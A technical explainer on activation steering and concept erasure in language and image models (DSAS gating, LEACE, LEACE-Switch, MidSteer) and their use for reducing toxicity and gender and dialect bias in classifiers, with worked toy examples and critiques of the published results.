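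Each layer has its own gate, which acts on one token at a time. Nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, so the researchers train the gate, a linear classifier, on the average activation of each sentence. They use only 32 sentences per set, and with thousands of coordinates a linear classifier can separate almost any 64 points, however they are labelled. To limit this overfitting, they first reduce the activations to the five directions in which they vary most. After training, they merge this reduction into the classifier's weights, so the gate adds little more computation per token than one dot product.

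DSAS works with any steering map, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and LinEAS, each with and without the gate. They also tested three methods that already adapt to the input. CAST turns steering on or off based on an activation's similarity to a stored vector. MERA scales the edit by the distance from a classifier's boundary, much as GCAV does. AlphaSteer learns a full matrix under a constraint meant to leave harmless text unaffected.

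For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the least toxic output without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table shows toxicity in percent on prompts designed to provoke it, with an arrow from the result without DSAS to the result with it.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
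| CAA | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The gate lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons. Each comparison uses the same steering map with and without the gate, so this is better evidence for varying the steering strength than the GCAV results. The gate helps because it allows stronger steering. A strong edit to every token soon damages the model's general abilities. If the edit mostly skips harmless tokens, the operator can raise the strength further without exceeding the same limit on damage. The gate's advantage over the other adaptive methods is less consistent. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST beat two of the three gated maps.

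The researchers also trained the gates and the LinEAS maps together. With only the usual LinEAS loss, the gates' values ended up near 1 for everything, because that loss doesn't penalise unnecessary edits. They therefore added the average squared change in the control activations to the loss. Joint training helped on Gemma, where toxicity fell to 1.6% or 0.9%, depending on the type of gate. It did not help on the smaller Qwen model, where toxicity was 5.2% or 6.1%, compared with 4.0% for separate training.

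In a small demonstration of the gate's effect on text, the source set was 32 sentences about bananas, the target set was 32 refusals, and each control sentence copied the structure of a banana sentence but was about something else. When the prompt was the start of a fairy tale about an old man and his sons, ungated CAA made the model continue with a passage about computer code. With the gate, the model continued the story, even at twice the strength.

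On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated models wrote about cheese, apples or a text file. The edit was meant to produce refusals, but none of the examples contained one. In this case the gate restricted the edit to the right texts, but the edit only removed the source concept.

DSAS depends on the quality of its classifiers. If a layer doesn't represent the concept linearly, the gate's output stays near 0.5 for every token, and the method becomes ordinary steering at half strength. The operator can skip layers where the classifier does badly. For the concept of bananas, the researchers steered only layers where the classifier's accuracy was above 75%.

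### Projection and reflection

An operator can't merge a gate into the model's weights, which is a reason to look for a single affine map that can run on every activation and leave most of them roughly unchanged.

The simplest candidates are the projection h − ⟨h, s⟩s and the reflection h − 2⟨h, s⟩s. Both leave an activation unchanged if it is perpendicular to s.

In the toy model, let s be the difference in means scaled to length 1, which is (−2, 1)/√5. Projection then moves both the source mean and the target mean to (0.4, 0.8), so it erases the linear distinction between them. Reflection moves the source mean to (−1.2, 1.6), beyond the target mean, and the target mean to (0.8, 0.6), only part of the way towards the source mean. This isn't quite a swap, because both formulas measure from the origin, which has no special meaning for the concept. Measuring from the overall mean μ fixes it.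 If half of the texts are source and half are target, μ is (1, ½), and the reflection

h − 2⟨h − μ, s⟩s

exchanges (2, 0) and (0, 1) exactly.

Being perpendicular to s is a poor test of whether activations are unrelated to the concept if they vary much more in some directions than in others, or if their coordinates are correlated. For example, if long texts tend to be toxic in the training data, a direction for length could be perpendicular to s even though positions along the two directions are correlated. Whitening removes this problem by multiplying h − μ by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of all the activations together. The whitened activations have a variance of 1 in every direction and uncorrelated coordinates, so two directions are perpendicular exactly when positions along them are uncorrelated.

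### Erasing a concept with LEACE

The remaining ingredient is the cross-covariance, which measures how far a concept is linearly present in the activations. Let z be 1 for texts that show the concept and 0 for the rest, and let p be the share of texts that show it. The cross-covariance is the vector

c = E[(h − μ)(z − p)] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ is the average activation of texts with the concept and μ₀ is the average of texts without it. For a yes-or-no concept it is therefore the difference in means, multiplied by a number that depends on how common the concept is. In the toy model with equal halves, and z = 1 for source texts, c is ¼ × (2, −1) = (0.5, −0.25). It is zero exactly when the two averages are equal, which is the condition for erasure.

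An affine map f(h) = Wh + b changes the cross-covariance c between activations and label to Wc. Erasure requires Wc = 0. A swap requires Wc = −c, which reverses the sign of the relationship. Turning a source concept with cross-covariance c_s into a separate target concept with cross-covariance c_t requires Wc_s = c_t.

Gaintseva and colleagues solve the two switching problems with Lagrange multipliers, following Belrose and colleagues' earlier solution for erasure. A shorter argument works for all three problems. Let t be the vector that Wc must equal. Under this constraint, we want the map f that minimizes the average squared distance between h and f(h).

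1. Set b = μ − Wμ. This keeps the overall average in place, so the cost is only tr((W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ).
2. Write K = (W − I)Σ^(1/2) and u = Σ^(−1/2)c, so that u is the whitened cross-covariance. The cost is now the sum of the squared entries of K, and the requirement becomes Ku = t − c.
3. Each row of K must therefore have a particular product with u. The shortest row with that product is a multiple of u, which gives K = (t − c)uᵀ/(uᵀu).
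4. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) on the right and adding I gives

W = I + (t − c)uᵀΣ^(−1/2) / (uᵀu)

With t = 0, this is the LEACE formula for a single concept:

W = I − Σ^(1/2) (uuᵀ/(uᵀu)) Σ^(−1/2) and b = μ − Wμ

Read from right to left, the matrix whitens the activation, finds its component along u, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. If the activations are already white and centred on zero, this reduces to the ordinary projection h − ⟨h, s⟩s. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that ordinary projection is therefore a special case of LEACE.

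For the toy clouds in equal halves, the covariance of all the activations is [3.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1.25], and the formula gives

W ≈ [0.38, 0.77; 0.31, 0.62]

LEACE moves (4, 1) to about (2.5, 1.7), while an ordinary projection centred on the mean moves it to (1.8, 2.1). Both maps shift the point in the direction (−2, 1), but they measure how much of the concept it contains along different directions. The projection also uses (−2, 1) for this, while LEACE uses the classifier's normal vector, (−0.8, 1). As a result, LEACE moves the toy activations by an average squared distance of 3.17, compared with 3.45 for the projection.

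### From erasure to switching

With t = −c, the general formula gives the map that Gaintseva and colleagues call LEACE-Switch:

W = I − 2Σ^(1/2) (uuᵀ/(uᵀu)) Σ^(−1/2) and b = μ − Wμ

It moves activations twice as far as LEACE does, just as a reflection moves a point twice as far as a projection. It assumes that every text either has the concept or lacks it, and it always steers in both directions.

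LEACE-Switch swaps the source and target means only if the two groups are equally large. It reflects each mean through the overall mean, which is closer to the larger group's mean. If only 10% of the toy texts were source, the overall mean would be (0.2, 0.9). LEACE-Switch would then send the source mean to (−1.6, 1.8), well past the target mean, and the target mean to (0.4, 0.8). An operator who wants a true swap should therefore balance the data first.

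MidSteer, short for "minimal disturbance concept steering", uses separate labels for the source and the target, so a text can also belong to neither. Setting t = c_t in the general formula, and writing u_s and u_t for the two whitened cross-covariances, gives

W = I + Σ^(1/2) (u_t − u_s) (u_sᵀ/(u_sᵀu_s)) Σ^(−1/2) and b = μ − Wμ

The formula divides by u_sᵀu_s, so it works only if the source has a non-zero cross-covariance with the activations at that layer, meaning that the average source activation differs from the overall average there. If the difference is small, the divisor is close to zero and the map mostly amplifies estimation errors. The map can also switch several pairs of concepts at once, provided the sources' cross-covariances are linearly independent. If the target never occurs, u_t is zero and MidSteer becomes LEACE.

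We can compare the maps in whitened coordinates, with the average of all text at (0, 0), the source at (1, 0) and the target at (0, 1). Projection and reflection use the direction from the source to the target, (−1, 1)/√2.

| Map | Matrix | Source (1, 0) | Target (0, 1) | All text (0, 0) | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (−1, 1) | identity | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
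| Projection | [½, ½; ½, ½] | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Reflection | [0, 1; 1, 0] | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 |
| MidSteer | [0, 0; 1, 1] | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 |

Only MidSteer moves the source to the target while leaving both the target and the overall average in place. It moves activations exactly as far on average as the plain shift does, but concentrates the movement on texts that contain the source. It loses information because it sets the first coordinate to zero for every text. Reflection loses no information, and applying it again undoes it.

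### When the target really stays in place

The example works so neatly because the whitened source and target directions are perpendicular. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to rewrite the MidSteer formula. If the source and the target are equally common, it simplifies to

f(h) = h + a(h)(μ_t − μ_s)

a(h) = (μ_s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (μ_s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ_s − μ)

MidSteer is therefore difference-in-means steering with a strength a(h) that depends on the input, much like DSAS. The strength is 1 at the source mean and 0 at the overall mean. Because it is linear, it can also be negative or greater than 1, unlike a gate restricted to values between 0 and 1. On unrelated texts, the strength averages zero only if their average is uncorrelated with the source, and the activations of individual texts still shift slightly in one direction or the other.

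The target mean stays in place only if the strength at the target mean is zero, which is not the case in the main toy example. General text has its mean at (1, 0). The source mean differs from it by (1, 0) and the target mean by (−1, 1). These differences point partly in opposite directions, and if the covariance of general text is the identity, the strength at the target mean is −1. MidSteer then swaps the two means, moving the source mean from (2, 0) to (0, 1) as intended but also moving the target mean from (0, 1) to (2, 0).

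When every text is either source or target, c_t = −c_s and the MidSteer formula reduces to the LEACE-Switch formula, which swaps the two concepts. MidSteer would therefore swap male and female in a set of biographies labelled only male or female, and someone who wants to move only the male biographies needs a gate. Toxic and non-toxic text have the same problem if "non-toxic" means everything else. MidSteer is more useful when the target is a narrower concept and most text is neither source nor target, which may be why Gaintseva and colleagues test a switch from toxicity to helpfulness.

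Related concepts cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the source is "horse", the target is "motorcycle", and texts about cows have an average strength of 0.2, because cows and horses have a lot in common. MidSteer would then shift the cow activations by a fifth of the distance from horses to motorcycles. Multiplying the whole edit by 5 would shift them by the full distance.

Gaintseva and colleagues estimate the cross-covariances from 1,000 prompts and the overall covariance from 50,000 unrelated ones. Estimating the overall covariance took under half an hour for a 14-billion-parameter model, and it only has to be done once per model. In a test on Llama 2 7B, using more than about 5,000 unrelated prompts made little difference. The operator can merge the finished map into the model's weights, so steering doesn't slow the model down.

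### Turning horses into motorcycles

Gaintseva and colleagues tested switching on three pairs of objects: horse to motorcycle, dog to cat, and chihuahua to muffin. For each pair, they put the source and target words into 80 prompt templates and generated ten outputs per prompt. A good switch should turn horses into motorcycles but leave motorcycles as they are. They also ran the templates with four unrelated words at varying distances from the pair. For horse to motorcycle, these were cow, pig, dog and legislator.

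The clearest results come from SDXL, a model that generates pictures from text. The first four columns of numbers are CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches a word. The last two are FID scores, which measure how much steering changed the pictures for a prompt, with 0 meaning no change. Reflection and LEACE-Switch used a strength of 2 and MidSteer used 1, the values at which each should produce a full switch.

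| Method | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: horse | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle | Change to motorcycles | Change to cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 | | |
| Reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

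All three methods turn horses into motorcycles. Reflection and LEACE-Switch also turn motorcycles into horses, as the theory predicts, while MidSteer leaves motorcycles almost unchanged. Whitening and centring seem to do most to protect cows, since LEACE-Switch protects them nearly as well as MidSteer does. Pictures of legislators did not benefit in this way, and reflection changed them slightly less than the other two methods did.

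MidSteer stops preserving cows at higher strengths. At strength 2, the cow score for cow prompts fell from 72.7 to 65.9. At strength 3, it was 51.0, and the pictures matched "motorcycle" better than "cow".

### The same test on language models

For text, the researchers applied the maps to the output of every attention step and asked another language model to score, from 0 to 10, how relevant each answer was to a word. The table shows the results of using MidSteer to switch the concept "dog" to "cat" in Llama 2 7B Chat, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

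| Strength | Dog prompts: dog | Dog prompts: cat | Cat prompts: cat | Wolf prompts: wolf | Wolf prompts: cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.7 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

At a strength of 1, which in theory should produce a complete switch, the edit has almost no effect. The same is true for the other two pairs. One likely reason is that the edit changes only the attention outputs, while the word "dog" in the prompt also affects the activations through other parts of the model. In SDXL, the prompt influences the picture mainly through the edited steps, which would explain why a strength of 1 is enough there.

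A strength of 3 works well for all three pairs. At 5, the target also appears in answers about related animals, and some answers about wolves become answers about cats. At that strength, steering from chihuahuas to muffins lowered the dog score on dog prompts from 9.7 to 3.7. The score for legislators, who have little in common with any of the pairs, stayed at 8.5 or higher throughout.

The other maps did worse on dogs and cats. At a strength of 3, reflection gave dog prompts a cat score of only 5.1 and made the model respond to most cat prompts with text about dogs. The difference was smaller for horses and motorcycles. At a strength of 2, reflection had a motorcycle score of 7.6 on horse prompts and 9.2 on motorcycle prompts, compared with 8.6 and 9.8 for MidSteer.

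Qwen 2.5 7B is a partial exception to MidSteer's lead. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, reflection at a strength of 2 reduced the dog score on dog prompts to 3.2, while MidSteer got no lower than 4.3 at any strength up to 5. MidSteer reached a higher cat score, 8.3 compared with 7.5. With reflection, this model's responses to most cat prompts were still about cats, which would not happen in a true swap. That could be because the version of reflection tested measures from the origin instead of the overall mean.

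The choice of judge affects the size of the scores. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsteered text about wolves relevance scores of nearly 8 for "dog", while GPT-4o-mini gave about 3. Both judges ranked the three methods in the same order for Llama 2, the only model they both scored.

These prompts are also easy cases, because each one names its object. "Write a short story about a horse" clearly contains the source concept, and Qwen 2.5 14B steered with MidSteer wrote about a community of motorcycles living on the plains. Toxicity is rarely named so explicitly in a text, and MidSteer's effect on it was much smaller. The experiments also don't test mean matching with a gate, the obvious competitor. Until someone compares the two on the same model and prompts, the main practical argument for MidSteer is that it adds no computation while the model runs.

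## Male to female: steering for fairer classification

The goal of the first worked example is a classifier that identifies women's professions from their biographies as reliably as men's.

### The biographies

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The job title is the label a classifier has to predict from the rest of the biography. The 28 professions range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The gender labels come from the pronouns in each biography.

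One of their classifiers, which used only the set of words in each biography, recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but only

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 11.6%

of the surgeons it recognised. A recruiter who relied on this classifier would therefore see an even more male profession than the real one. The same thing happens whenever the smaller group also has the lower recognition rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of selection, with each round drawing on the people recognised in the last, and the imbalance kept growing.

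Deleting first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" narrowed the gaps and hardly changed overall accuracy, but large gaps remained in some professions. On data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, a neural network could still guess a person's gender correctly 68.2% of the time from the remaining text, using words such as "husband" and "women". So many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would leave little text, which is a reason to edit the activations instead.

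### The true-positive-rate gap

The true positive rate for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier recognises. The gap for profession y is the difference between the two genders:

gap(y) = TPR(men, y) − TPR(women, y)

To combine K professions into one number, Singh and colleagues take the root mean square:

√( (1/K) Σ gap(y)² )

Suppose there are three professions. The surgeons' figures below are the real ones, and the other two rows are invented.

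| Profession | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.710 | 0.545 | 0.165 |
| Nurse | 0.600 | 0.750 | −0.150 |
| Teacher | 0.680 | 0.700 | −0.020 |

The gaps average about −0.002 because those for surgeons and nurses almost cancel. Squaring removes the signs, so the gaps don't cancel in the root mean square, which is 0.129.

This measure gives rappers the same weight as professors, although there are 84 times as many professors. It also picks up noise from small groups, so even a classifier with no bias would score above zero. For example, if a profession has 50 women in the test data and the classifier's true rate for them is 0.7, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.065.

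### The experiment

Singh and colleagues ran the experiment on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, models released between 2018 and 2023.

1. Run each biography through the model and keep one activation from the last layer. For GPT-2 and Llama 2 this is the last token's. For BERT it is the activation of a special token placed at the start of the text.
2. Fit the steering map from male to female on the training biographies.
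3. Apply the map to every activation that the gate (96.8% accurate) classifies as male.
4. Train a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to predict the profession from the edited activations.

The edit comes after the model's last layer, so it can affect only the profession classifier. A later master's thesis, *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models* (Singh, 2025), describes adding a small constant to the diagonal of the source covariance when there are too few data points to invert it. The constant is 10⁻⁵ in the bias experiments.

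The comparison includes LEACE, which erases the linear distinction between the genders, and a 2023 post-processing method by Xian and colleagues, which adjusts a trained classifier's predictions without changing the activations. Singh and colleagues set the post-processing method to reduce the gap as much as possible.

| Model | Method | Root mean square gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.155 | 0.799 |
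| | LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 |
| | Post-processing | 0.146 | 0.742 |
| | Mean matching | 0.141 | 0.797 |
| | Mean and covariance matching | 0.093 | 0.785 |
| GPT-2 | None | 0.168 | 0.676 |
| | LEACE | 0.093 | 0.670 |
| | Post-processing | 0.112 | 0.627 |
| | Mean matching | 0.094 | 0.670 |
| | Mean and covariance matching | 0.070 | 0.660 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| | LEACE | 0.133 | 0.795 |
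| | Mean matching | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| | Mean and covariance matching | 0.085 | 0.783 |

Post-processing has no row for Llama 2 because it failed to converge on that model.

Mean and covariance matching gave the smallest gap on all three models, cutting it by about 40% on BERT and Llama 2 and by 58% on GPT-2, while accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. Post-processing reduced the gap less and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Matching only the mean cut the gap by 44% on GPT-2 but by only 3% on Llama 2, where accuracy rose slightly for no obvious reason.

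The table has no margins of error, so differences of a few thousandths, such as the one between LEACE and mean matching on GPT-2, mean little. Covariance matching's advantage is much larger and appears on every model. Singh and colleagues don't compare any of these methods with deleting names and pronouns.

The edit can change more than gender. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) includes biographies converted back into text after steering with MiMiC and a variant of it. In one sample, a woman who co-wrote a particular book became a man who is "the author or co-author of many books". Converting the biographies back into text may have caused some of these changes, but a shift fitted on men's and women's biographies would probably also change whatever else differs between them.

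### Why equal averages can leave a gap

After mean matching, no linear classifier can recover gender from the activations better than chance (apart from the gate's errors). The profession classifier is linear, yet its gap on Llama 2 hardly changed, because mean matching compares all men with all women, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession.

Suppose there are only surgeons and nurses, in equal numbers, and one coordinate of the activation represents the profession. Surgeons average 1 and nurses average 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, regardless of gender. Surgeons make up 80% of the men and 20% of the women. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 recognises 89% of the surgeons of either gender, so the gap between genders is zero.

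The men's average is 0.8 and the women's is 0.2, so mean matching subtracts 0.6 from every man's value. Male surgeons now average 0.4 and male nurses −0.6, while female surgeons still average 1 and female nurses 0. With the best new threshold, 0.2, the classifier correctly classifies 69% of male surgeons and 98% of female surgeons, so mean matching has created a gap of 29 percentage points where there was none.

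Covariance matching would do the same here because both genders have the same spread. Its better results on real biographies must come from differences this example leaves out, and the published experiments don't identify them.

One could instead compute the difference between men and women within each profession and average these differences. In the example, that vector is zero, so the edit would correctly do nothing. But a classifier could still guess gender from the profession, which would matter if the purpose is to stop anyone from inferring gender from the activations, but not if it is to equalize recognition rates. Singh and colleagues didn't test this version.

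### Bias by neighbours

Removing a gender direction can also leave men and women in separate clusters. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this in word embeddings for two debiasing methods, including Bolukbasi and colleagues' removal of the gender direction. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Words with the same stereotype stay together because most pairs of neutral words keep nearly the same similarity as before.

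A clustering algorithm split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups without seeing the labels. After debiasing with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, the groups still matched the original bias for 92.5% of words, down from 99.9%. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. With the second method, which trains new embeddings with gender confined to one coordinate, the classifier's accuracy was 96.5%.

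Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more realistic danger than biased analogies. A program that screens job applications could learn to favour some stereotypically male words and then extend the preference to their neighbours, without using a gendered pronoun. They propose measuring a word's bias by the share of its nearest neighbours that were originally biased towards one gender.

Singh and colleagues turn this into a comparison of average squared distances. For two activations drawn independently from groups with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the average is

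E‖h₁ − h₂‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂)

If texts from the same group are closer together than texts from different groups, the groups form clusters. The toy clouds from the earlier sections give these values:

| Edit | Two source texts | One source, one target | Two target texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Mean matching | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 4 | 4 | 4 |

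After mean matching, the target texts are still closer on average to each other than to the source texts. Once the covariances match too, the average squared distance is the same within the source texts, within the target texts and between the two groups. This holds for any distributions with finite means and covariances, so the activations needn't be Gaussian.

The guarantee is limited because the formula uses only the total variance of each group. Shifting the source cloud and then shrinking it evenly in all directions would also satisfy it. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, an average over all pairs is also a poor guide to a text's nearest neighbours. Two groups could have identical means and covariances and still form many small single-gender clusters.

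They therefore sampled 1,000 biographies, found the nearest neighbours of each by cosine similarity, and counted how many had the same gender. Matching both the mean and covariance mixed the genders better than matching the mean alone. With 128 neighbours, roughly 52% had the same gender, slightly above the random level of about 50%. Singh and colleagues give the random level as 52% because that is the share of biographies about men, but a randomly chosen pair matches with probability 0.52² + 0.48² ≈ 0.50. Using 128 neighbours is also a loose test of local structure, because that is about an eighth of the sample.

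### The dialect experiment

In the biographies, the relationship between gender and profession is fixed. Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could control how strongly the protected concept was related to the label. They used tweets in African-American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), with positive or negative sentiment inferred from the emojis. The classifier predicts sentiment, and the protected concept is dialect instead of gender.

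Every data set contained equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets, and equal numbers of positive and negative ones. The data sets differed only in how much dialect and sentiment overlapped. Half of the AAE tweets were positive in the balanced version, while in the most skewed version 95% of the AAE tweets were positive and 95% of the SAE tweets were negative. The researchers steered the SAE activations in Llama 2 7B towards AAE and trained a logistic regression on the result. In the table, "both" means mean and covariance matching.

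| AAE tweets that are positive | Gap: unedited | Gap: mean | Gap: both | Accuracy: unedited | Accuracy: mean | Accuracy: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.838 |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.866 | 0.812 | 0.804 |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| 90% | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.687 |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.907 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

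Without steering, the gap grows with the skew. Singh and colleagues write that steering completely removes this dependence. This is roughly true for skews up to 90%, over which the remaining gap has no clear trend, but at 95% the gap rises to 0.069 with mean matching and 0.086 with both mean and covariance matching. Unlike with the biographies, adding covariance matching has no advantage over mean matching alone.

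The paper reports two inconsistent sets of accuracy figures. The table uses those from the appendix, where accuracy at the most skewed split falls from 90.7% to 64.7%. The main text gives a fall from 75.9% to 75.1% at the balanced split, and an accuracy of 63.5% at the most skewed one. Singh's thesis repeats both sets without explaining the difference. In both, the final accuracy at the most skewed split is low, given that guessing would be right half the time.

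Some loss of accuracy is expected. At the most skewed split, a classifier could reach 95% accuracy by looking only at the dialect, so the unedited score of 0.907 probably depends partly on dialect. If steering removed only that shortcut, accuracy should fall to about 0.845, its value on balanced data. The further drop of 20 points probably has the same cause as the gap between surgeons.

Let p be the share of AAE tweets that are positive, and suppose one coordinate is 1 for positive tweets and 0 for negative ones. The AAE average is p and the SAE average is 1 − p, so mean matching adds 2p − 1 to every SAE tweet. The distance between the average positive tweet and the average negative tweet then shrinks from 1 to

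1 − (2p − 1)²

At p = 0.8, 64% of the distance remains, and at p = 0.95 only 19%. At p = 0.95, the negative SAE tweets end up at 0.9, close to the positive AAE tweets at 1, and these two groups make up 95% of the data. The steering vector was meant to represent dialect, but on skewed data it mostly represents sentiment. Fitting the map on a balanced sample would avoid this, if there are enough tweets of the rarer kinds.

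### Finding a gender vector without labelled texts

All of these methods need texts with gender labels. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, use the model's own predictions instead. They give a chat model a sentence, ask which gender it describes, and read the probabilities of the next word. Two short word lists, with entries such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man", turn these into a disparity score:

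s(x) = P(female words) − P(male words)

A prompt x counts as female if its score is above 0.05, as male if it is below −0.05, and as neutral otherwise. For the female prompts, the researchers take a weighted average of the activations, measured from the neutral average h₀:

v_f = Σ s(x)(h_x − h₀) / Σ s(x)

The method computes v_m from the male prompts in the same way, scales both vectors to length 1, and subtracts v_m from v_f. Prompts with a stronger disparity count for more. The neutral average matters only because the vectors are scaled; otherwise it would cancel out in the subtraction. In the toy example with unweighted averages, subtracting the neutral average and scaling turns the steering vector by only about 4 degrees.

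Cyberey and colleagues then applied the projection described earlier at one layer and every token. This erases gender along the vector instead of steering male to female. They tested it on eight models, several from 2024, with 800 female and 800 male prompts per model. The bias score is the root mean square of the disparity scores on new prompts.

| Model | No edit | Plain difference in means | Weighted vector |
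|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The weighted vector did better than the plain difference in means on six models, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. On average it lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.18, while the plain difference in means lowered it to 0.28. Changing the 0.05 threshold to values between 0.01 and 0.3 had little effect.

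Steering does not reliably work well where an activation's position along the vector correlates strongly with the disparity score, though the researchers suggest it works best there. The correlation was 0.98 in both Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B, but steering removed nearly all of the bias score in Mistral Nemo and only half of it in Llama.

A low score isn't always desirable either, because the researchers replaced the explicitly gendered words in only half of the sentences. If a sentence still says "she", the right answer to the question is "female", and a model with a score of zero could no longer give it. The test shows that the edit controls the model's answers about gender, but it doesn't measure whether the model treats men and women fairly.

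The transfer tests come closer to that question, but they cover only Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model. In the first test, the model fills in a missing pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. Positions along the vector still had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preference for female or male pronouns. But most activations were too far towards the female side, so the edit undercorrected sentences where the model preferred male pronouns. A stronger edit didn't help, but subtracting the average activation of a third of the new sentences moved the preferences closer to zero. So the vector's direction carried over to the new task but its zero point didn't, and an operator would need sample texts from each new task to find the right zero point.

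In the second test, the model answered questions such as what job a person with a given first name has in a hospital. Before the edit, "nurse" and "doctor" differed most between feminine and masculine names in healthcare, and "software engineer" and "product manager" differed most in technology. The edit narrowed the differences for most of the top job titles. Cyberey and colleagues present both transfer results as charts without an overall number, and say the results need more rigorous testing.

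### Objections to steering on gender

All of these experiments treat gender as having two values. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their pronoun labels erase people who don't fit either one. Singh and colleagues say they chose binary concepts for convenience, not as a norm, but accept that the choice may reinforce harmful norms. The mathematics could handle more groups, with a separate map from each group to a common target, but the biographies have no labels for anyone else.

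Cyberey and colleagues add that a single gender dimension can hide bias against people who belong to several groups at once. A classifier might treat men and women equally on average, and Black and white people equally on average, but still do badly on Black women.

Another objection is that steering male activations towards female ones seems to make one gender the standard for the other. Singh and colleagues warn that shifting activations in a particular direction may accidentally reinforce biases. They also report, without giving numbers, that preliminary experiments were not very sensitive to the direction.

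There is a mathematical reason to expect this. With mean matching, the operator can either add v to the men's activations or subtract it from the women's. The two edited data sets differ only in that every activation in one is shifted by v, and a logistic regression trained afterwards can compensate by adjusting its constant term. With covariance matching, the female-to-male map is the inverse of the male-to-female map. One edited data set is then an invertible affine transformation of the other, and the classifier can compensate by adjusting its weights. Its predictions would be the same either way, unless the training penalises large weights.

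This argument depends on retraining the classifier. If someone steers the input to an existing classifier, the direction of steering matters a lot. Making male surgeons look like female surgeons to the classifier from *Bias in Bios* might just lower the share it recognizes as surgeons from 71% towards 54.5%.

That example also raises doubts about whether equal error rates are the right aim. The gap would be zero if the classifier recognised 54.5% of each group, although no woman would be better off. The gap also doesn't count false positives, such as nurses whom the classifier labels as surgeons. And equal rates preserve any existing imbalance. If women are 14.6% of surgeons, they will be 14.6% of the surgeons the classifier recognises.

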